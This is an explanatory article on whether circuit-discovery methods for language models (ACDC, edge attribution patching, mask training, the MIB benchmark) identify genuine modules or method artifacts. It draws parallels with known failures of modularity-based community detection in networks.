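# Do circuit-discovery methods find real modules in language models, or artifacts of the method?

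## What a circuit is and what would make it a module

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that, according to the researchers who found it, produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. Researchers traced the early circuits by hand and now use algorithms for much of the search.

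A module is more than a circuit. It is a part of a model that does one job across inputs and that someone can change without changing much else. People often talk about circuits as if they were modules, but whether they are is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the methods measure.

### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, or list of numbers, and processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Each of these components reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its result back, where later components can read it. Finally, the model converts the stream at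 the last position into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

Since the contributions add up, a head in layer 2 can directly affect an MLP block in layer 9. The computation graph, whose nodes are the components, therefore has an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and some of the edges connecting them. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is a head or an MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if a node is a single MLP neuron.

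The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, does this. On average the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The circuit they proposed has 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the name that remains. Two heads lower the score of the right answer.

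Those 26 heads rely on other parts of the model. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in all their main experiments, and when they knocked out every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer perform the task. So "the IOI circuit" means the heads that matter while much of the rest of the model is still running.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Most circuit discovery builds on an experiment called activation patching. The prompt above serves as the clean input. Changing its second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted input, for which the right completion is "John". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores each component's activation, the vector it writes to the stream. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one head's activation with the one stored from the corrupted run. If "Mary" loses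 most of its lead over "John", the answer depended on what that head wrote. If the lead remains, either the head did not matter or something else made up for the loss.

Patching works in two directions, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as noising and denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test necessity, while denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test sufficiency. The two tests can pick out different parts of the same mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit in which the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace", one head and one neuron all take part. Noising picks out all of them, but denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring it alone brings the behaviour back.

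Patching a node alters the input to every later component, but an experimenter can limit the change to one of them by patching a single edge.

To test a whole circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it by replacing those components' activations with other values. Zero ablation uses zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses each component's average activation over some set of prompts. Resample ablation uses each component's activation on another input, usually a corrupted version of the prompt, so it is activation patching applied to many components at once.

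These choices change what the circuit has to do. Averaging over many sentences in which a name comes next removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that a name is due. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the machinery for deciding that a name is due, and mean ablation if they take that decision as given. They also show the effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. That edge belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, so the prompts alone do not determine the circuit.

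The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The formula that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, that is, the model with every component ablated. The IOI circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it scored 3.10. Wang and colleagues reported the plain ratio, 87%. Suppose the empty circuit still favoured the right name by 0.5 (an invented figure). The formula would then give (3.10 − 0.5) / (3.56 − 0.5), or 0.85.

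A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score. When Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of whole nodes, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness was well above 1.

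Faithfulness tests only whether a circuit is sufficient for the one behaviour under study. It does not test what happens when someone removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model.

### What "module" can mean

In network science, a module is defined structurally as a community, a group of nodes with stronger links to one another than expected under a stated rule. This definition is hard to apply to transformers because the residual stream links every component to every later one. Counting edges is therefore uninformative, and a structural claim about a transformer needs some measure of how much each edge carries.

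The functional sense concerns what a part does. Tests of circuits have mostly looked at necessity (the behaviour fails without the circuit) and sufficiency (it survives with the circuit alone). Li and Subramani argue for two further requirements, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across different examples of one task. To measure this, they extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keep the components that appear in at least, say, half of them, and calculate what share of a typical example's circuit those components cover. To measure specificity, they ablate a task's own circuit, record how far accuracy on the task falls, and subtract the average fall on that task when they ablate other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that the circuit matters to the task about as much as other tasks' circuits do on average.

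A network's structure is poor evidence of how its parts function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports experiments on networks with adjustable links between sub-networks. Networks with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity, and only very sparse connections between the sub-networks guaranteed specialisation.

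A test can also miss modules that exist. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use the neuroscientist's criterion of double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second. They trained small recurrent networks on several cognitive tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation index of 0.00 for that pair of tasks. The index was 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and 0.47 after a more general linear transformation. The two functions were therefore partly separable, but along directions that did not line up with individual neurons. A circuit made of heads or neurons might fail a specificity test for the same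 reason, so failure at that level does not prove that the model has no modules.

The third sense is interventional and has a longer history outside AI. The psychologist Sternberg (1999) treats parts of a process as modules if they are "separately modifiable", meaning that one experimental factor changes part A but not part B, and another changes B but not A. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, similarly requires that it be possible in principle to change the behaviour of one part of a mechanism independently of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, each equation in a causal model stands for an autonomous mechanism that one can disrupt without disrupting the rest.

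A transformer meets Pearl's condition almost trivially, because zeroing one head leaves the weights of all the other heads unchanged. But it changes the input to everything downstream, which may change many of the model's behaviours. For a language model, the interventional sense of modularity that matters is therefore the more demanding one, which requires the model's other behaviours to stay the same.

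Pearl and Woodward, among others, take modularity to be a general feature of causal systems, while Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that there can be causality without it. Her view seems the safer working assumption for circuits, because a patching experiment can show that a head contributes to an answer, and it may still be impossible to change that contribution without changing many others.

The senses of "module" can coincide. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to navigate grid worlds while penalising long connections between neurons. Densely linked groups of neurons emerged that matched movement along different axes, and the researchers confirmed the groups' roles by changing the weights directly. But the training pushed those networks towards modularity, and GPT-2 small was not trained that way.

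A toy model shows that a circuit can be faithful without being a module. Component M prepares information about the words in a prompt. It feeds head A, which writes the missing name, and four other heads that handle dates, sums, rhymes and quotations. Head B reads the prompt directly and writes the name only if A has not. A search for the name-completion circuit returns M and A. With everything else ablated, they score 4, the same as the full model, and the empty circuit scores 0, so faithfulness is a perfect 1.

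Yet the circuit has only one internal link, from M to A, and five links to outside components, including one from A to B, since B's output depends on whether A has written anything. If someone knocks out M and A, B supplies the name, so the circuit is not necessary for its own task, but the four unrelated abilities fail. The circuit may well be consistent, appearing for every prompt, but it is not specific. Any change to M also changes what the four other heads receive.

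Real models have heads like Head B. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Shi and colleagues later put the IOI circuit through three strict statistical tests. The tests checked whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt, whether the performance of the rest of the model without the circuit is independent of the full model's, and whether every edge in the circuit is needed. The IOI circuit failed all three. Two circuits hard-coded into small models passed all three, so the tests can be passed.

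### Selecting one part or dividing the whole

Network scientists have their own procedure for finding parts, called community detection, and its failures are well documented. It divides a whole network into groups, with every node in exactly one group. The best-known score for such a partition is modularity, written Q, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Calculating Q does not involve any particular behaviour of the network.

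Circuit-discovery algorithms search in different ways, but Makou and colleagues observe that researchers typically use them to produce a single subgraph for a target behaviour. The rest of the model forms the complement, and the search does not show how the complement is organised. Unlike the groups in a partition, circuits for two different behaviours can overlap, even sharing half their heads.

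This difference matters to whether circuits are artifacts because it determines which criticisms of partitioning methods also apply to circuit discovery. For example, the resolution limit is the failure of a partition score to separate groups smaller than a size set by the whole network. Circuit discovery does not usually optimise a partition score, so if a circuit combines two mechanisms, the cause must be something else, and the resolution limit is only an analogy.

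Degeneracy, where many different solutions have nearly the same score, applies directly to circuits because it requires only a score and many candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, enumerated the candidate circuits in networks small enough to allow it and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Any method that keeps the best of many candidates also risks finding groups in random networks, and measuring that risk for circuits requires comparison with a null model, a randomised case with nothing to find. Some researchers do run community detection on a language model's neurons, and the whole critique applies directly to their results.

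The interventional sense matters most for safety work. Li and Subramani point out that applications such as model editing and safety interventions assume that circuits are modular, but in their experiments, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous skill from a model needs to leave its other skills intact. Removing even a faithful circuit will leave the dangerous skill in place if the model has a backup route, and will damage other skills if they share the circuit's components. Monitoring has a weaker requirement because it doesn't change the model, but the circuit still has to be active during the behaviour and rarely at other times. In the toy model, an alarm attached to M would go off during four other jobs, and one attached to A would miss every name that B supplied.

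## How the algorithms choose which parts belong to a circuit

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and almost any subset that connects the input to the output is a candidate circuit. There are too many candidates to test them all, so every discovery algorithm takes a shortcut. The shortcuts differ in how they treat parts that do the same work.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. A researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric, and decides what counts as a node in the graph. The researcher then runs a long series of patching experiments to remove the parts that the behaviour does not need. The algorithms automate only the patching, so the researcher still makes the other choices, including how to corrupt the prompts.

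In an invented example, a model has two internal parts, *a* and *b*, like two heads that both write the right name. The model's output is min(1, *a* + *b*), their sum capped at 1. Both parts equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output is 1 with both parts or either one alone, and 0 with neither.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces what an edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and runs the model. It then compares the new next-token probabilities with the full model's, usually by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *G* is the full model, *H* is what remains of the graph and *e* is the edge on trial, ACDC deletes *e*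 for good when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The analyst chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ generally gives a smaller circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC tests each edge by removing it from *H*, which already excludes the edges deleted earlier. In the example, suppose the metric is the change in the output and τ is 0.1. If ACDC tests *a* first, the output stays at 1, so it deletes *a*. Removing *b* would then lower the output from 1 to 0, so it keeps *b*. If ACDC tests *b* first, it deletes *b* and keeps *a*.

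The order of removal is therefore one of the method's settings. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. Renumbering the heads would not change the model, but when two heads in one layer do the same work, it could change which one appears in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected the results in one of their experiments.

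The parts ACDC selects also depend on the metric and the activations it patches in. When it used the logit difference on the IOI task, it missed the heads that lower the right answer's score. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched with corrupted activations, but patching with zeros recovered the correct circuit perfectly at any positive threshold.

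### Estimating importance from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, can take a very long time. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

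$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

The term in brackets is how much patching would change *u*'s output. The gradient, computed on the clean prompt, is the rate at which the metric *m* changes with small changes in *v*'s input. If the metric changed linearly with that input, their product would be exactly the effect of patching the edge.

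According to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the edges. But it cannot use KL divergence from the full model as its metric. Before any patching, the model's output is the same as the full model's, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC, a result they call surprising because EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept could improve the result further, so they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

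In the example, EAP gives both *a* and *b* a score of zero. The two parts sum to 2, above the cap of 1, so slightly reducing either one leaves the output at 1 and the gradient is zero. Exact patching of *a* alone or *b* alone would also show no effect, so a better approximation would not help. The problem is measuring one part at a time. In the denoising direction, each part scores 1, since restoring either one to the corrupted run restores the output. The two scores add up to 2, although the parts together can only raise the output by 1.

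Real models have the same problem. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patching the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small and of patching the backup heads that take over from them. Patching the backup heads had the larger effect, 0.74 compared with 0.14, because they compensate when the Name Mover Heads are patched. When the researchers prevented compensation by holding components downstream of the patched heads at their normal values, patching the Name Mover Heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

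EAP-IG, a later version of EAP, uses integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, write the general score for a component *h* as

$$\text{score}(h) = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\Big|_{x_i}, \qquad x_i = \tfrac{i}{n}\,x_{\text{clean}} + \left(1 - \tfrac{i}{n}\right)x_{\text{corrupted}}$$

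As *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each part is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each part scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole effect of 1. With only five steps, each part scores 0.4, because the gradient is 1 at two of the five points. The even split depends on raising the two parts together. If *a* rose first and *b* second, *a* would score 1 and *b* would score 0.

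To turn scores into a circuit, the analyst usually averages each edge's score over all the prompts, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). In the example, EAP-IG scores *a* and *b* equally at 0.5, but either one alone gives a faithfulness of 1. The rule therefore keeps whichever part the sorting routine puts first and discards the other.

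Edges can also be ranked by either signed or absolute score. A strong edge that works against the right answer ranks near the top by absolute score and at the bottom by signed score. Averaging scores across prompts can also hide an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team dealt with this by repeatedly resampling the prompts and dropping edges whose scores did not keep the same sign.

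### Training a mask

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP choose all the edges together. Each edge has a mask value that switches it on or off, and gradient descent adjusts the whole mask while the model's own weights stay fixed. As Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Edge Pruning replaces a switched-off edge with its corrupted or average activation. DiscoGP uses zeros, so its circuit has to work without any information from the rest of the model. DiscoGP's objective has three terms:

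$$\text{loss} = F + \alpha S + \beta K$$

The fidelity term *F* is small if the circuit behaves like the full model, and the sparsity term *S* is small if the circuit keeps few edges. The completeness term *K* is small if the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit. The analyst sets the weights α and β. Edge Pruning balances only fidelity and sparsity.

A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so DiscoGP trains a number $l_e$ for each edge and computes a soft switch from it:

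$$s_e = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_e - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{T}\right)$$

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random draws between 0 and 1, and *T* sets how sharply the result switches between 0 and 1. DiscoGP rounds the result to 0 or 1 when it runs the model but uses the unrounded value to compute gradients. Because of the random draws, training tests different combinations of edges.

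Suppose a mask keeps *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability *q*, pays 1 if the output is lost, and pays 0.1 for each part it keeps. The expected loss is

$$(1-p)(1-q) + 0.1\,(p+q)$$

The loss is 1 if neither part is kept, 0.2 if both are and 0.1 if exactly one is. Training could in principle stall at *p* = *q* = 0.9, where the loss is 0.19, but this point is unstable. If noise pushes *p* slightly above 0.9, *b* becomes a little less useful, the penalty lowers *q*, and *a* becomes more useful. Training ends with one part on and the other off, and which one stays on depends on the random seed.

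DiscoGP's completeness term changes this outcome. If the circuit contains only *a*, its complement contains *b* and still outputs 1. With a large enough β, the best mask keeps both parts. So the arbitrary choice results partly from the objective, and an analyst who wants all the redundant parts can choose an objective that favors keeping them.

Two methods from 2026 train a ranking of the parts instead of a single mask. MAttr, from Arora and colleagues, draws a random circuit size at every training step and softly keeps that many of the top-ranked parts, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The older mask methods need a separate training run for each circuit size, so getting circuits of many sizes from them takes about 50 times as much compute. Arora and colleagues also prove that MAttr's first gradient matches a variant of the simple gradient score, and that a single training step matches, on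 average, a form of integrated gradients. MAttr would still leave *a* and *b* tied, because they would always receive the same gradient.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' algorithm, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads and shrinks the sets during training. Patching two parts, *a* and *b*, together can lower the output from 1 to 0 even when testing either part alone would not reveal the effect. On all three models they studied, starting with larger sets worked better than training on single heads throughout.

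Every method needs a graph, a dataset, a corruption and a metric. The main remaining settings are these:

| Method | Usual metric | What sets the circuit's size | What settles a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence | Threshold τ | Order of removal |
| EAP | Logit or probability difference | Number of edges, or a faithfulness target | Sorting order |
| EAP-IG | As for EAP, averaged over a chosen path and number of steps | As for EAP | Sorting order |
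| Edge Pruning, DiscoGP | Fidelity loss | Weight of the sparsity penalty | Random seed |

When parts of the model are redundant, all of these methods choose arbitrarily which ones to include in the circuit, unless the analyst deliberately keeps tied parts or adds a term such as completeness. The choice matters much less when the parts are not redundant. If the output were *a* × *b*, removing either part would reduce it to 0. ACDC would keep both parts regardless of the order in which it tested them, both gradient methods would give them equal nonzero scores, and one part alone would never reach the faithfulness target. A mask with the same small penalty would also keep both.

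### What the MIB benchmark rewards

The main public comparison of these methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and MIB measures the faithfulness of each. It then summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

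$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Higher is better for CPR, even above 1, and lower is better for CMD.

Arad and colleagues report that in the 2025 shared task built on MIB, EAP and EAP-IG both had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. EAP's CPR was 1.20 and EAP-IG's was 1.85. Combining EAP variants with a learned mask raised CPR to 2.43, while the team that filtered out edges with unstable signs did especially well on CMD. EAP-IG's CPR curve averages 1.85, so its average distance from 1 is at least 0.85. The method's CMD of 0.03 must therefore come from different circuits than its CPR.

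MAttr took first place on MIB's leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score this high means that MAttr's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits help find the parts that promote an answer, but they are poor copies of the model. Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high score at one circuit size can offset failure at another. Second, large circuits dominate the area under the curve, and circuits with 0.1% to 1% of the edges take up less than 1% of its width. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

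The ranking changes on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those from a single untuned run of JuntaLearner on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. When they added up 1 − CMD across the combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0. Most of MAttr's lead on CPR came from overshooting the full model. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MAttr, which is trained to maximise the logit difference. MAttr's average curve also rose earlier than JuntaLearner's, so its small circuits did recover the behaviour well.

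*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for a correct result. A method that correctly finds a strong component working against the right answer may put it in a small circuit, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. Even so, CMD seems the better measure for anyone who wants to explain what the model does, since the full model includes such components. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a gradient method called RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the model, had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. That comparison used the baselines from the original MIB paper, so it predates MAttr.

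Neither score checks a circuit against a correct answer. MIB includes a test model with a planted circuit, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for ordinary transformers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the circuit, which CPR and CMD don't capture. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, MAttr beat JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in eight. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage to the task in twelve, and in thirteen it gave a better balance between damage to that task and damage to others. The likely reason is that MAttr's training patches everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, whereas JuntaLearner's patches the circuit itself, as the removal test does.

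### Why the smallest faithful circuit need not be unique

Analysts usually want a circuit that is faithful and as small as possible. In the example, *a* alone and *b* alone are each perfectly faithful, and no smaller circuit works. These two circuits meet both criteria equally well but have no parts in common.

The number of ties grows quickly with the number of steps. If a behaviour needs ten steps, and each step has two interchangeable parts that can do it, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits of ten parts, all perfectly faithful and equally small. If two runs break ties at random, their circuits will share about five of their ten parts. The two circuits will contain about fifteen different parts in total, so their overlap is about 5/15, or 0.33. Someone who compared only the lists of parts could easily conclude that the model has two mechanisms for the task.

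Makou and colleagues think something similar happens in real models. Greedy pruning has to choose among redundant edges, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. In their view, each run of an algorithm such as ACDC may return one of a set of interchangeable circuits.

A loose test of faithfulness can make circuits with quite different edges look equally good. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that the circuit uses, even if the algorithm selected only one of those edges, so the test can add many of the same edges to different circuits. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges.

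Completeness helps in the example but doesn't guarantee a unique circuit in a language model. Chen and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small that satisfied all three of DiscoGP's terms but shared few edges. This can happen because a circuit's complement can contain a second working circuit and still fail as a whole, presumably when its other edges interfere.

Switching off the behaviour in the example would require removing both *a* and *b*, but a search for the smallest faithful circuit will never return both.

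## What goes wrong when networks are divided into communities

Researchers who divide networks into communities found that different divisions can be equally good before the search for circuits in language models began. Failures in community detection are easier to study than those in circuit discovery, because the score being optimised is a short formula and anyone can work out small examples exactly. Much of this research concerns modularity, which *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) still lists among the most widely adopted criteria.

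### How modularity scores a partition

For a network with *L* links, modularity is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $l_s$ is the number of links inside group *s* and $d_s$ is the total degree of its nodes, meaning the number of link ends attached to them. To see where the second term comes from, imagine cutting every link in half and rejoining the 2*L* loose ends at random. A given end belongs to group *s* with probability $d_s/2L$, so both ends of a random link belong to it with probability $(d_s/2L)^2$. Every node keeps its number of links, but its partners are random. This randomised network is the null model behind Q.

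If the whole network forms one group, Q is 0, because all the links fall inside that group, as they would if placed at random. Q can approach 1 but not exceed it. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the usual rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 clearly indicates communities.

There are far too many possible partitions to score every one, so researchers use shortcuts. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes one at a time to whichever group raises the score most. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that moving a node can leave its old group in two pieces with no link between them, and that the algorithm cannot split the group once it has become a single node. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's communities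 were badly connected and up to 16% were in separate pieces. Their Leiden algorithm, which some researchers now run on the neurons of language models, can break up a group before treating it as a single node. They prove that its communities are always connected.

Leiden is a better way of searching for a high score. It doesn't help when the highest score belongs to the wrong partition.

### How small communities disappear

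Suppose that $l_{12}$ links run between groups 1 and 2, and the search considers merging them. Those links would become internal, which adds $l_{12}/L$ to Q. The chance term would grow as well, because $(d_1+d_2)^2$ is larger than $d_1^2 + d_2^2$ by $2d_1d_2$. The net change is

$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{12}}{L} - \frac{d_1 d_2}{2L^2}$$

so merging raises the score whenever

$$l_{12} > \frac{d_1 d_2}{2L}$$

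The right-hand side is the number of links expected between the two groups by chance. If the rest of the network grows while the two groups stay the same, *L* increases and this number falls. Once the number drops below 1, a single link between the groups is enough to merge them, however dense they are inside.

Maximizing modularity can merge small groups that are clearly separate, a problem called the resolution limit. Fortunato and Barthélemy consider two groups that each have *l* internal links, one link to each other and one link to the rest of the network. Modularity merges them if *l* is below roughly $\sqrt{L/2}$, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. In a network with a million links, that is about 700 links, so two sets of 38 people in which everybody knows everybody else would count as one community if a single friendship connected them. Groups with more outside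 links can be merged even when they are much larger, with up to a quarter of all the links in the network.

Their clearest example is a ring of cliques. A clique is a group in which every node links to every other. Take 30 cliques of 5 nodes each and join neighbouring cliques by single links to form a ring. Each clique has 10 internal links, so the ring has 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 links, and each clique has a total degree of 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. Chance would put 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 links between two neighbouring cliques. There is actually one, so merging them raises the score:

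$$Q_{\text{single}} = 30\left[\frac{10}{330} - \left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right] = 0.876 \qquad Q_{\text{pairs}} = 15\left[\frac{21}{330} - \left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right] = 0.888$$

The wrong answer wins, and a perfect search would return it.

In a ring of *n* cliques of *m* nodes, with one link between neighbours, each clique has a total degree of *m*(*m* − 1) + 2, and the number of links expected by chance between two neighbours is (*m*(*m* − 1) + 2) / *n*. Maximizing modularity merges neighbouring cliques when this number falls below the one actual link, which happens once *n* exceeds *m*(*m* − 1) + 2, or 22 for cliques of five. It therefore separates the cliques in a ring of 20 but merges them in a ring of 30, although each clique and its surroundings are identical in both. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009)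 extends the calculation to larger groups. With cliques of five, groups of three have higher modularity than pairs once there are more than 66 cliques, and groups of four have higher modularity than groups of three above 132.

Fortunato and Barthélemy looked for the same effect in five real networks. They found the partition with the highest modularity they could, then maximised modularity again inside each community. The gene regulation network of yeast went from 9 communities to 57, and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* went from 4 to 15. Each of the smaller groups still had more internal links than expected by chance in the whole network, but splitting the communities lowered the overall modularity, from 0.740 to 0.677 for yeast. Maximising modularity can therefore miss groups that meet its own criterion for a community.

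Good and colleagues trace the resolution limit to the null model, which assumes that any node could link to any other. In a variant of the ring, they kept the total weight of each clique's outside links but spread it evenly over all the other cliques. The weight between any two cliques was then far below the weight expected by chance (about 0.07, compared with an expected 0.73, for 30 cliques of five), and merging cliques never raised the score. The resolution limit is therefore worst in sparse networks, where two groups have either no link or at least one whole link between them.

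### Many partitions with nearly the same score

In the ring of 30 cliques, two partitions tie for the highest Q, 0.888. Clique 1 can pair with clique 2 or with clique 30, and either choice fixes all the other pairs, so the two partitions have no pair in common. Each merger adds only 0.0008 to Q, so leaving some pairs unmerged barely lowers it. There are 1,860,498 ways to divide the ring into single cliques and neighbouring pairs, and all of them have a Q between 0.876 and 0.888.

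Good and colleagues show that this degeneracy is common in networks with many communities, even when the resolution limit doesn't apply. If a network consists of *k* sparsely connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine the groups if they form a chain, and as many as the *k*th Bell number if they all link to one another. For 20 groups, that is between about 500,000 and 52 trillion. Combining many groups lowers Q more than a single merger does, so these partitions don't all score equally well. But for rings of cliques like this one, Good and colleagues prove that the number of partitions within 10% of the best score grows exponentially with the number of cliques, which makes the best partition harder to identify.

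Having many partitions with nearly equal scores would matter less if they differed only in details. To check this, the researchers sampled about 1,200 partitions of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*'s metabolic network, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 links. They took the high-scoring partitions, kept the nine largest groups in each, and merged the remaining nodes into one group. If the partitions had differed mainly in their small groups, they should have looked alike after this step, but the average distance between them fell by only 0.05%. Almost half of the disagreement involved the two largest groups.

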